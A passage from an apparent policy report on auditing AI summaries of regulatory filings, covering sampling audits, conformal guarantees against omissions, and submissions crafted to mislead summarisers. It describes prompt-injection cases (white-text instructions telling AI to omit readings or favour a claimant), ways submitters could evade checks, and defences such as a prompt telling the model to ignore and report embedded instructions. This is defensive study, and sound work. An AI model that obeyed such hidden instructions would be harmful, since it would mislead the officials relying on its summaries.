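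The model helps only if it disagrees with officers less often than summaries fail, which here means on fewer than about 3% of summaries. Current AI judges may disagree more often than that. When Fox and colleagues ran their severity-graded fact list on real medical notes, it flagged 22% of the apparently complete ones. With that many false alarms, the combined estimate would have a standard error of over two percentage points, and the regulator would do better to ignore the model. In *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol gave different verdicts on the validity of 14% of 700 financial disclosure records extracted by AI. Checking validity is a different task from finding omissions, but the result suggests that even leading judges disagree too often to measure rare failures.

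Later versions of the method give less weight to a poor judge, which limits the harm. A noisy judge might still help choose strata, so that officers read more of the filings whose summaries it flags. The audit still needs a random sample marked by humans, as do conformal methods, a family of techniques for giving statistical guarantees. When officers find very few failures, the standard errors above are unreliable and the regulator should use the exact bounds instead.

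### An audit plan for a permitting regulator

Suppose an environmental regulator each year receives 2,700 routine applications averaging 30 pages, 300 complex ones averaging 150 pages, and about 20 very large filings like the basin file. Its annual audit could work as follows.

1. Before the year starts, the regulator publishes its definition of failure, its tolerance and its decision rule. A summary fails if it omits or distorts a fact that the written rubric classes as critical. The regulator will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5% in each group. It also records the versions of the model, instructions and extraction software, and starts a new audit if any of them changes substantially.
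2. For every application, ordinary software compares the pages in the original filing with the pages that produced text. An officer reads any page that didn't. If nobody can read a page in a sampled filing, the summary counts as a failure, just as auditors normally count an item they can't check as a deviation.
3. A computer randomly selects 150 routine and 150 complex applications over the year. It selects each one only after the system has written the summary, so nobody can give the sampled cases special treatment.
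4. An officer with no other role in the case reads each selected filing in full, lists the critical facts, and only then opens the summary. A second officer independently reads 50 of the filings, half from each group. A third settles disagreements.
5. The regulator runs 50 test copies with one seeded fact each, mainly in tables, scanned pages and late letters. It also adds seeded passages to the officers' reading to measure how many they catch.
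6. For each very large filing, the case officer reads all the monitoring tables and expert letters, then 300 random passages from the rest. In the basin file this comes to about 300 pages, or ten hours.

At two minutes a page, the reading would take about 1,250 hours a year, including 875 for the complex applications, compared with about 6,900 hours to read every filing in full. The saving is worthwhile but not dramatic for a regulator of this size. A regulator with ten times as many routine and complex applications could use samples of the same size for those groups.

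The system passes in each group if no more than two of the 150 summaries fail. With two failures the upper bound is 4.7%, and with three it is 5.7%, which is above the tolerance. If the seeded passages show that officers catch only 80% of critical facts, the limit drops to one failure, because the upper bound for one failure, 3.7%, becomes 4.6% when divided by 0.8. The rule also rejects some good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass in a given group 81% of the time, and in both groups only about two-thirds of the time. A larger sample would make these mistaken rejections less common but require more reading.

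If the system fails in a group, officers read every filing in that group in full until the supplier fixes the problem and a fresh sample passes. If the system misses more than five of the 50 seeded facts, officers read in full the kinds of document in which it missed them.

Four findings trigger a full reading of an individual filing before a decision:

- An automatic check, an objector or an officer shows that the summary omits a critical fact.
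- The system's log shows that it never read a document, and the missing material is too extensive for an officer to check separately.
- One of the 300 random passages from a very large filing is material and missing from the summary. In the basin file, one such passage would suggest about 33 among the 9,900 in that stratum, and the 95% upper bound would be over 150.
- The decision could cause serious harm that later monitoring or conditions couldn't reverse.

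Under this plan, the case officer would find the chloride reading in the monitoring tables, see that it was missing from the summary, and have to read the rest of the basin file. At an assumed £50 an hour, 133 hours of reading would cost about £6,650, compared with £20 million of damage if the regulator enlarged a leaking basin.

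## What a statistical guarantee against omissions promises

A sampling audit measures how often a finished system fails. The filings that officers read in full for an audit can also show how sensitive an omission check must be to meet the regulator's chosen target. Conformal methods do this with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers less than a phrase like "95% guaranteed" suggests.

### Choosing a threshold from past files

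Suppose software scores every passage in a filing for how likely it is to be a material omission, and an official reads every passage that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold means more reading and fewer missed omissions. To choose the threshold, the regulator needs calibration files, which are past filings whose omissions it already knows. The loss on a file is the share of its omissions that the check misses, from 0 to 1.

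Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule. With n calibration files, the regulator picks the highest threshold for which

(total loss on the calibration files + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

and applies it to the next file. Their theorem states that the expected loss on that file is then no higher than the target, however good or bad the scoring model is. It has two main conditions. Lowering the threshold must never increase the loss, and the past and new files must be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging stream of filings are exchangeable.

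The proof starts with the case where the regulator also knows the loss on the new file. It could then choose a threshold that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 files within the target. Under exchangeability, the new file is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss equals that average. In practice the regulator doesn't know the new file's loss, but the loss can't exceed 1, so the rule assumes the worst case and adds 1 to the total.

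With 99 calibration files and a 5% target, the total loss may be at most 4, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. That could be four files in which the check missed everything, or 40 files in which it missed a tenth. With 19 files, only a total loss of zero meets the target, since (0 + 1)/20 is 5%. With 18 files, no threshold qualifies, and the official has to read everything.

The rule meets its guarantee when its conditions hold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the software missed an average of 9.87%.

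### Extracts that keep the important sentences

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, applied a closely related method to summaries made of sentences copied from the source. A language model scores each sentence for importance, and the software keeps those above a threshold set using 100 calibration documents. The user chooses the share of important sentences a summary must keep and the share of documents in which it must do so.

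When the target was to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents, scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash let the software remove between 14% and 49% of the text, depending on the type of document. Only 10% of the sentences in transcripts of company earnings calls were important, but the software removed just 37% of the sentences. At that rate, an extract of the basin file would be about 2,500 pages long. A better scoring model would shorten the extract without affecting the guarantee.

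When simply asked to keep the important content, GPT-4o mini met the requested level in only 55–70% of its summaries of the earnings calls, against a target of 80%. It did much better at the same length when it rewrote the extract instead, but the guarantee covers only the extract, because the model can drop anything when it rewrites. The theorem's first condition can also fail at this step, since a model given a longer extract might omit a fact that it kept from a shorter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to some losses that don't meet this condition, provided that adding one more file to the calibration set changes the result little.

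### How CARE uses two thresholds

CARE, the omission detector built by Bedi and colleagues, uses GPT-5-mini to grade every source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage, then averages each set of grades into a score. It flags sentences that pass thresholds for both importance and likelihood of being missing from the summary. The importance score could also come from past summaries, as in Lin and colleagues' detector.

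The simple rule doesn't work with two thresholds. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated one for coverage, the second threshold filtered out real omissions. The average share missed rose to between 19% and 50% across datasets, against a target of 15%. It would also be unsafe to try all 441 combinations on the calibration files and keep the one that met the target while flagging the least text, because some combinations would meet the target by luck.

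CARE therefore uses a procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021). Before looking at any results, the researchers order the combinations from those that flag the most text to those that flag the least. They then test each in turn for strong evidence that its true average loss is within the target, and stop at the first that fails. CARE uses the passing combination that flags the least text. With 95% confidence, the average loss on future documents is at most 15%. This guarantee requires at least 19 calibration documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05.

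Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five collections of documents, averaging over 100 random splits into calibration and test files.

| Source documents | Sentences per document | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences flagged | Documents with at least one missed omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 2.0% | 26% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 5.7% | 29% | 12% |
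| Hospital notes | 115 | 10.4% | 62% | 63% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 7.4% | 72% | 56% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 359 | 9.1% | 66% | 94% |

CARE met the target on all five types, but on the three longer ones it did so by flagging most of the source. If it flagged 62–72% of the basin file, the official would have 2,500 to 2,900 pages to read. The computing would cost about $240 if the cost per sentence were the same as for the hospital stays.

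The guarantee also doesn't measure how good the judge is. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, met the same target on the conversations by flagging 84% of the sentences. A regulator should therefore ask a supplier both what its system guarantees and how much text it flags on filings of realistic length.

### The guarantee is about an average

Suppose a check finds nine of the ten omissions in the basin summary and misses the chloride reading. The loss on that file is only 0.1, which would be within CARE's target. The last column of the table shows how common such misses are in long documents.

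The regulator can fix this by setting a file's loss to 1 if the check misses any critical omission and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control still applies. Bedi and colleagues warn that a guarantee against any missed omission in long documents would require flagging substantially more text. Restricting the loss to critical facts should reduce the extra reading.

An average can also hide a type of filing on which the system always fails. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right 95% of the time overall but never for patients under 25. In the audit plan, the regulator's check could miss a critical omission in every one of the 20 or so very large filings and add less than one percentage point to the overall failure rate. The paper explains that no method can guarantee its accuracy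 for each individual case without assumptions about the data, unless its predictions are too vague to be useful. Here, that would mean flagging the whole filing.

Calibrating separately for each type of file, however, makes the guarantee hold within each group, as Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*. Every group then needs its own calibration files. At a 5% target, a group with fewer than 19 gets the most cautious setting, even if the check has missed nothing so far. They prove that no fixed rule using only that group's files can avoid this without further assumptions. Reading 19 filings the size of the basin file in full would take about 2,500 hours, and a single missed critical omission among them would mean reading more. Dividing files by five yes-or-no features would create 32 groups, which would need at least 608 calibration files in total.

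Regulators could compromise by pooling small groups, as *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) did with rare categories in a study of AI agents. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) instead moves each small group's threshold towards the overall one. Either approach needs fewer files but gives up the exact guarantee for each small group.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the average is taken over possible calibration sets as well as new files. A regulator calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months, so an unlucky calibration set affects every file checked in that time. With 99 calibration files, a 5% target and the all-or-nothing loss, the chance of choosing a threshold whose true failure rate is above 8% is roughly one in ten. The Learn-Then-Test procedure limits this risk, much as the confidence bounds in a sampling audit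 do, but it requires more reading. In one of Bedi and colleagues' comparisons, using it instead of conformal risk control raised the share of conversation text flagged from 21.2% to 30.5%.

### Who decided what was important?

The theorem assumes the labels on the calibration files are correct. CARE's labels came from GPT-5, which compared each document with a single human-written summary. When Bedi and colleagues rescored 15 of the conversations using two clinicians' labels, CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician and 21.0%, well above the 15% target, according to the other. On 16 sets of hospital notes, it missed about 10% according to both clinicians.

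Random labelling mistakes mainly make a system withhold output too often. *IntroConformal* (2026), a study of AI descriptions of images, flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random. The system then withheld its output 77% of the time instead of 25%, and its true error rate fell.

Mistakes that the labelling model and the judge share are more dangerous. Bedi and colleagues simulated such mistakes for CARE's separate check on fabrications, and the share of summaries of hospital-stay notes with an undetected fabrication rose from 13% to 27%. The same could happen with omissions. If the labelling model and the judge both fail to flag an important row in an appendix table, the calibration files will record no loss when the check misses it.

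Human labels reduce this risk, particularly if the officers open the appendices. At two minutes a page, reading 99 complex applications of 150 pages each would take 495 hours. The regulator could save time by using last year's audit files to calibrate this year's check, but it would need new files to audit the check.

Human labellers also disagree, as the two clinicians did. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest letting each user calibrate to their own idea of importance. For a regulator that needs one threshold for everybody, Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that calibrating for several losses and taking the most cautious threshold controls all the losses. A hydrogeologist and a planner could each label the files, and the official would read enough to satisfy both.

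### New kinds of filing

Suppose a tenth of this year's filings concern battery storage sites and none of the calibration files do, so the past and new files are no longer exchangeable. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that the failure rate can then rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new filings, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Here that distance is ten percentage points, so the guaranteed limit on the failure rate rises from 5% to 15% across all filings, and there is no guarantee for the battery storage filings taken alone.

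In practice the damage may be smaller. Bedi and colleagues calibrated omission thresholds on each of their five collections and applied them to the other four. The average share missed stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds were cautious to begin with, which left room for error.

If only the mix of known types has changed, the regulator can give more weight to calibration files of the types that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee when the weights are right. Reweighting can't help with a type that has never appeared before, so the regulator has to recalibrate for it. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* recommends measuring how far new cases have drifted and recalibrating shortly before the old threshold would fail to meet the target. For a new type of filing with its own 5% target, officers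 would have to read at least the first 19 in full.

### When submitters adapt

Using the check can change the filings. If applicants learn that it rarely flags rows in appendix tables, more of them may put unfavorable readings there, and the calibration files will no longer resemble new filings.

Mahrous and Di Pietro measure the strength of this response with a number L, which is higher when a small change to the system causes a large change in what people submit. They ask what can be guaranteed once the system and the people have settled into a stable pattern. If L is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can both meet the target in every such situation and give useful results. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)². This factor is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9, so 99 calibration files would become roughly 400 or 9,900. L is higher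 when manipulation is easy, and an applicant can move a reading from the main report to an appendix with almost no effort.

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recalibrating in stages. The regulator would start with the safest threshold, which flags everything, and loosen it a little at a time. Before each step, it would collect and label new filings submitted under the current threshold and add a safety margin for how submitters might respond to the next one. The method keeps the risk within the target at every stage with high probability, but only if the margin is large enough. Nobody knows how strongly submitters will respond, so the regulator has to estimate this from experience. The regulator also has to keep reading new filings in full, and saves little time in the early rounds.

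A regulator could also anticipate the changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the loss on each calibration file is the highest loss across a specified set of alterations. The regulator could move the critical reading in each past file to a footnote, an appendix or a scanned page, and calibrate on whichever version the check handles worst. The guarantee would cover only those alterations.

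## Submissions written to mislead the summariser

Applicants who know how a regulator's software works can tailor a submission to the software as well as to the official. They can bury an unfavourable measurement in an appendix, hide instructions to the AI, word a fact so that it seems unimportant, or flood the record with near-duplicate comments, and each of these tactics resembles something that honest people do.

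| Tactic | In the basin file | Ordinary practice that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The company uses white text on a white page to ask AI systems to omit the groundwater readings. | A covering letter openly asks readers to start with the consultants' conclusion. |
| Burial | The company surrounds the chloride row with 2,000 extra pages of routine readings. | The rules require every reading, and the company supplies them all in date order. |
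| Downplaying | A footnote calls the reading a local variation and leaves out the limit. | The consultants give the reading and the limit, then argue that road salt explains it. |
| Flooding | The company's agent sends 3,000 reworded letters under invented names. | 3,000 employees sign the same letter. |

A hidden instruction differs from a covering letter because it tries to influence the reader secretly. Judge Walter Spader sanctioned a litigant in Connecticut for hiding instructions in court filings, reasoning that people who want to influence a decision must do so openly, where the other side can respond. He compared the conduct to a party arranging for an automated agent to contact a juror secretly (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*).

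This test doesn't help with burial or downplaying, because every word is visible. Whether either is deceptive depends on why the company arranged the file as it did, which a regulator can rarely prove. Its consultants may, for example, put all monitoring data in appendices out of habit. The checks for omissions work the same way whatever the motive, which matters only for penalties.

Even hidden text can be innocent. Searchable scans usually contain an invisible layer of text, and images often carry descriptions for blind readers. Some submitters may not know that their documents contain hidden text. Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* describes a published finance report that contained instructions, in transparent text, for how AI systems should summarise the report. The publisher was reportedly as surprised as Turrin to learn of the text.

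Hidden text can also influence software without giving it an instruction. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reports that researchers found hidden instructions in 1% of 200,000 CVs. But according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции*, more than 90% of the hidden material was skills and keywords, so probably far fewer than 1% of the CVs contained real instructions. Hidden keywords could work in a filing too, because retrieval tends to select passages that resemble the official's question.

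### Hidden instructions found so far

The first widely reported cases were in research manuscripts. The newspaper Nikkei found papers from 14 institutions in eight countries that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to Jacobs in *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*. The UC3M Open Science Lab reports that 18 such manuscripts were found in July 2025. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identifies four types of instruction, from simple requests for a positive review to detailed frameworks for writing one.

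One author told Nikkei that the hidden text was a trap for "lazy reviewers", according to Smithsonian Magazine. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. A request for an unusual phrase would catch a reviewer just as well without improving the score. The Transmitter reports that the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, have since hidden messages in papers to make chatbots use such phrases, and that some researchers objected that this erodes trust. Publishers have no common policy on AI in peer review. Elsevier bans it, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it.

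Most of the confirmed court cases involving this technique, usually called prompt injection, are in Brazil, where many courts use AI to sort and summarise filings. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes a labour court's ruling of 12 May 2026 as the first reported judicial sanction. According to Tavares's *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA* (2026), the court fined two lawyers R$84,200 for white text that asked AI systems to contest their petition only superficially. The likely target was the opposing side's software. The lawyers said they were trying to protect their client from AI.

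A case in the state of Minas Gerais is more relevant to omissions, because a 20-page appeal contained hidden text instructing chatbots to favour the claimant in any summary. The opposing bank's law firm found the text, and the judge fined the claimant's lawyer R$8,100. In São Paulo, a petition filed in 2025 contained a hidden instruction that the court didn't identify until May 2026.

Brazil's Supreme Court had its first case of such a submission in September. The court's own detection tool caught the text (Agência Brasil, 2026, *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF*), and the lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish" (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). The fine was R$5,000 (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*). The Superior Court of Justice, a separate high court, opened an inquiry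 in May and by 11 November had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*).

Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* describes a Connecticut case as the first prompt injection it could identify in an American court. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, filed two documents on 24 July 2026 with tiny white text asking AI systems to agree with him. The court uses no AI to process documents, and Judge Spader noticed the odd white space while reading on paper. Elliott hid more messages after the judge warned him. He first said he was auditing the court's systems, then said the later messages were a joke. The judge left his case open but made him file everything in person, on paper.

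No publicly confirmed case involves a planning, environmental or drug filing, and there seems to be none in procurement either. However, National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that American officials may be summarising bids with undisclosed AI tools. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that regulators' files contain no hidden text, because the São Paulo petition went unnoticed for months and a regulator that never looks for hidden text is unlikely to find it.

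### Over-submission before AI

Submissions buried important points long before AI. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the American law professor Wendy Wagner argued that US rulemaking has no effective filter on what people submit. Agencies must deal with every significant comment or risk losing in court. Parties have reason to include everything, because they may be unable to raise an omitted point in court later. Adding length takes them little effort, while the agency has to work out what matters. Even when nobody acts in bad faith, groups that can afford to produce and read enormous records gain influence over those that can't, which is why Wagner called the result "information capture".

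AI makes long records easier to write as well as to read. When a summary has a fixed length, each addition to the file leaves less room for the rest. Suppose the company adds 2,000 pages, or 6,000 passages, to the basin file. If the final summary doesn't grow, merging discards 59 of every 60 statements, up from 39 of every 40.

Mass commenting predates today's chatbots. In 2021 New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of US net neutrality rules were fake. But one person can now produce long, varied and plausible documents. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes an English housing application that drew over 500 objection emails from a single resident, all apparently AI-generated. They included an error-filled 160-page report on the applicant's 35-page transport statement.

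In April 2026, Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who decides appeals over access to environmental records, replaced email appeals with a web form that limits the word count. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes an official who worried that appeals were sometimes so long that staff were "at risk of missing something". But another official wrote that the office hadn't yet seen many such appeals, and the office said it had no evidence of automated ones. These accounts show that overlong appeals exist but don't measure how common they are.

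An AI-written objection isn't necessarily misleading. Longwall describes an objector who asked ChatGPT what else to add to a letter and received new arguments about flooding and heritage. The objector may not have cared about flooding, but the site could still flood. Planning officers give a point the same weight whether one person or fifty people raise it, so large numbers of repetitive objections mainly harm the process by taking up officers' time and hiding the one letter that adds something.

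### Finding and containing hidden instructions

Defences against hidden instructions start before the text reaches the model. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, set out a sequence of these defences in *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (June 2026). The central idea is to keep a reliable version of what a person would ordinarily see on each page and summarise that version.

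One way to find hidden text is to turn each page into an image, read the image with text-recognition software, and compare the result with the text that a second program extracts from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text are hidden from readers. *ChatGPT* (2025) describes a defence that sends any mismatch to a detector trained to spot instructions.

Recognition errors also create mismatches. If the software misreads 1% of the roughly two million words in the basin file, it will produce about 20,000 false alarms. Flagging only runs of ten or more missing words would remove most of them. The comparison can also miss text that is too faint or small for a person to notice but clear enough for the software to read, because both versions will contain it. The CNJ therefore recommends also recording each passage's font size, colour, contrast and position.

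*O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (May 2026), from CIJMG, a centre for the Minas Gerais courts, proposes filters that would remove hidden text. The CNJ instead advises courts to set the text aside, log where it was and why the software excluded it, and let a person review it. The CNJ's approach is safer because automatic deletion destroys evidence of manipulation. Deleting the invisible layer of a scanned appendix could also leave the summariser with no text to process.

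The surviving text can still contain visible instructions, for example in a footnote on page 3,100 that no official will read. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the submitted text in one stream, so it can mistake one for the other. Developers mark where the submitted text begins and ends and tell the model to treat everything between the markers as material to analyse. CIJMG suggests that judges add a defensive prompt telling the model to ignore and report any instructions in the file. This prompt takes almost no effort to add, but the model can fail to follow it. CIJMG's version also asks the model to report whether it obeyed the hidden command, but that report is hard to rely on if the command has already affected the model's output.

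A fixed output format limits how much hidden instructions can change a summary. The CNJ suggests that a summary contain only fields such as the main facts, the requests, the points in dispute and the uncertainties, preferably with page references. Filters on the finished text can block confidential data or phrases that sound like a ruling, but they are much worse at catching omissions. The CNJ warns that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has shaped it.

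Summarising each submission separately limits the damage an instruction hidden in one of them can do. If the model sees only the company's report, an instruction in that report can't affect the summary of a neighbour's letter. The system still has to stop the instruction from passing into the report's summary, and from there into the merging step. If the system separates the material only by author, an instruction in the report can also affect the summary of the appendix with the chloride row, because the company wrote both. Dividing the basin file into smaller parts, such as 120, helps because an instruction in one part can directly affect only that part's summary.

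### Testing a suspect document

If officers suspect that a document is distorting the summary, they can remove it and run the system again. If facts from other documents appear only in the new summary, the removed document may have suppressed them. Model outputs vary between runs, so a single comparison is weak evidence. If the system is run ten times with the document and ten times without it, and a neighbour's report of salty well water appears in one summary with the document and nine without it, that would be strong evidence.

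If the basin file contains 200 documents and each reading costs $22, testing every document by removing them one at a time costs about $4,400 before any repeats. When officers already know of a fact that the summary wrongly omits, they can remove half of the other documents at a time and narrow down the source in about eight rounds. This works only if one document is responsible, because if two contain the same instruction, the summary will still omit the fact when either one is removed alone.

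The test also can't show that a document suppresses its own contents. If the instruction is in the same appendix as the chloride row, removing the appendix removes both. Officers would need to remove only the suspect passage.

### Grouping comments without losing the one that differs

Software can handle a large number of comments by grouping similar ones and summarising each group once, but it may treat two comments as the same when only one contains a material fact. If it groups letters that share 95% of their words, a 300-word letter can have 15 different words and still be grouped with the others. A neighbour needs only 12 to add "My well half a mile east has tasted of salt since March."

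A safer method is to find the wording the letters share, summarise it once, and treat everything left over as separate passages. The 3,000 letters about jobs then become one point with a count, plus a short list of additions for the official to read.

AI-written letters defeat this method because each can make the same point in different words. The software then has to compare claims instead of wording, and it may file the hydrogeologist's letter about hard frost under general worries about the liner. To reduce this risk, it can extract every specific claim before grouping and keep any that includes a location, measurement, date or cause found nowhere else in the group. Someone flooding the regulator with letters can invent such details, so this will still cause some false alarms. The summary should also report both the number of comments and the number of people whose identity the regulator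 has confirmed.

### How well the defences hold up

Defences that rely on the model have performed poorly in tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Newer models may resist better, but these results are a reason to distrust any failure rate measured on a fixed list of attacks.

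*ChatGPT* also describes an experiment by Keuper, who had several models review 1,000 conference papers with and without hidden instructions. Keuper found that simple instructions could raise the acceptance rate to 100%. Many of the models recommended accepting over 95% of papers even without the instructions, so their acceptance rates had little room to rise. Lawyers have also run informal tests, and Masnick and Moody report that some models quickly pointed out the hidden text but others didn't.

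Failure rates for checks that compare the visible page with the extracted text are harder to find, and none seems to come from regulatory filings. A regulator can measure its own system's failure rate by having staff plant harmless hidden text in copies of old files. The CNJ lists kinds of hiding to include, such as low-contrast text, comments, overlapping objects and text outside the visible page. If staff plant 60 items and the system catches them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 5%. That bound applies only to the kinds of hiding that staff thought to test, and the CNJ warns that very brief tests can create a false sense of security.

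None of these defences detects buried or downplayed information, because the text is visible and contains no instruction. The regulator depends on the checks for omissions to catch it, and a submitter can also learn to exploit those checks.

### How a submitter could adapt

Random sampling is the hardest check to evade, because a submitter can't know in advance which passages the regulator will choose. But a submitter can still make omissions harder to find by adding routine passages. A sample of 300 from the 10,500 passages that the basin summary doesn't use has a 25% chance of containing any of the ten omitted facts. Adding 6,000 routine passages lowers that chance to 17%, and the official would have to read about 470 passages to bring it back to 25%. If the company packed all ten facts into one passage of the original file, the chance with a sample of 300 would be only 3%.

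Salience models are easier to manipulate. An applicant with access to a similar model can reword a passage until it scores low. Padding also works against any check that examines a fixed number of passages. If the check covers the 2,000 most salient passages and the chloride row ranks 1,800th, adding 300 passages that score higher would push the row out of the check. If the check instead covered every passage above a fixed score, padding would give the official more to read but couldn't displace the row.

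A second model may protect less against deliberate manipulation than against ordinary errors, because a submitter can look for wording that misleads both models even if their ordinary errors are independent. Giving the second model only the visible text removes some of this shared weakness.

The instant summaries that help people in Greater Cambridge catch omissions would also let an applicant revise a document until the summary left out what they wanted to hide. To make this harder, a regulator could limit the number of previews, keep the drafts, and use a different version of the system for the final summary. It could also publish how its checks work but keep the exact questions and the random selection secret until submissions close.

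### Candour, signed indexes and penalties

Courts can already punish hidden instructions under existing rules. Judge Spader relied on his court's authority over its own proceedings, the duty of candour, and the good-faith certification that applies to every filing. CIJMG finds three possible grounds in Brazilian law: bad-faith litigation, contempt and, in the most serious cases, the crime of procedural fraud. That crime covers administrative as well as civil proceedings, so in principle it could apply to a permit application. A contempt fine requires a prior warning, and CIJMG suggests that judges first ask the party whether the document contains a hidden prompt. A regulator could put this question on its submission form, which would make it harder for applicants to claim ignorance.

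Disclosure rules for AI-written material are milder. Since September 2024, guidance from England's Planning Inspectorate has asked people to say where they used AI and to take responsibility for the facts. In a Wiltshire appeal, an inspector took the view that undeclared use would amount to unreasonable behaviour, which can lead to an order for costs. Such rules may discourage careless submissions, but they don't address the volume produced by the applicant, the main source of material in a file like the basin's.

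The rules could instead require the applicant to supply a signed index of adverse data. It would list every reading above a limit, every failed test and every contrary expert opinion, with page numbers, and a named director would certify it as complete. The chloride reading would take one line. Omissions are hard to find without such an index, but if the company left the reading out of it, the certificate would be false and anyone could prove this by citing a single page of the filing.

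An applicant could hide the reading again by listing thousands of trivial items. The same problem has arisen in American patent law, where applicants must disclose material information and may respond with enormous lists. The patent office's manual advises them to highlight the documents they know to be most significant. A regulator could require the same, allowing, say, three pages for the most serious items and an annex for the rest.

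Penalties have to reflect the chance of getting caught. Suppose the company would have to pay for the £2 million investigation if it disclosed the chloride reading. If the regulator's checks would expose a false index 25% of the time, and the company would then pay for the investigation plus a fine, hiding the reading is profitable unless the fine exceeds £6 million. At a 5% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed £38 million. Few regulators can impose that much, so better detection is likely to deter more than a higher maximum fine. Revoking a permit obtained with a false certificate would also increase the penalty.

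Regulators need to take more care when penalising members of the public. If a neighbour hides an instruction to the summariser in a letter that also reports salty well water, the regulator can punish the neighbour but still has to consider the report about the water.

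## What evaluations inside government have found

Government bodies have published more about the time AI summaries save than about the facts they leave out. An evaluation can detect omissions only if someone reads the source and marks the summary down for missing facts. The Home Office came closer to doing this than most government bodies when it evaluated its asylum interview tool, and its results have also drawn the most criticism.

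### The Home Office pilot

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office tried it in two decision-making units in 2024, for eight weeks from May and again for eight weeks from September. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first period and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it each time. Across both periods, caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and those without it logged 95, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

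In the Home Office's evaluation, technical specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers used it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information. This design could detect omissions, but the Home Office didn't explain how the specialists decided that something was missing. It also published one figure for both faults, so readers can't tell how many of the removed summaries had omissions.

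The Home Office checked a sample of decisions from each group in the pilot and found their quality similar. But the caseworkers had used only summaries that the specialists had approved, so the comparison shows little about how faulty summaries would affect decisions. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, a gap of nearly seven percentage points between the groups could still have been due to chance, assuming one decision in ten was unsound.

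The survey of users was smaller still. Only 26 caseworkers responded after the first period and six after the second, so the Home Office left the second survey out. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were six of those 26. Even if the 26 were typical of all users, the true share could be anywhere from 11% to 42%. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a report by the news site Context that half of the tool's testers said it gave them incorrect information.

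Only 42% of respondents felt the summary gave them the right amount of information, but this figure doesn't show how many of the others wanted more and how many wanted less. To keep the pilot simple, the designers left out references from the summary to the transcript, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result.

### Checks since the national rollout

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to a written answer to Parliament by Norris, then the immigration minister (*Asylum*, 2026). By the end of July, Home Office experts had checked 203 summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, citing the department's replies to freedom-of-information requests. That is a failure rate of 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 28% if the experts chose the summaries at random.

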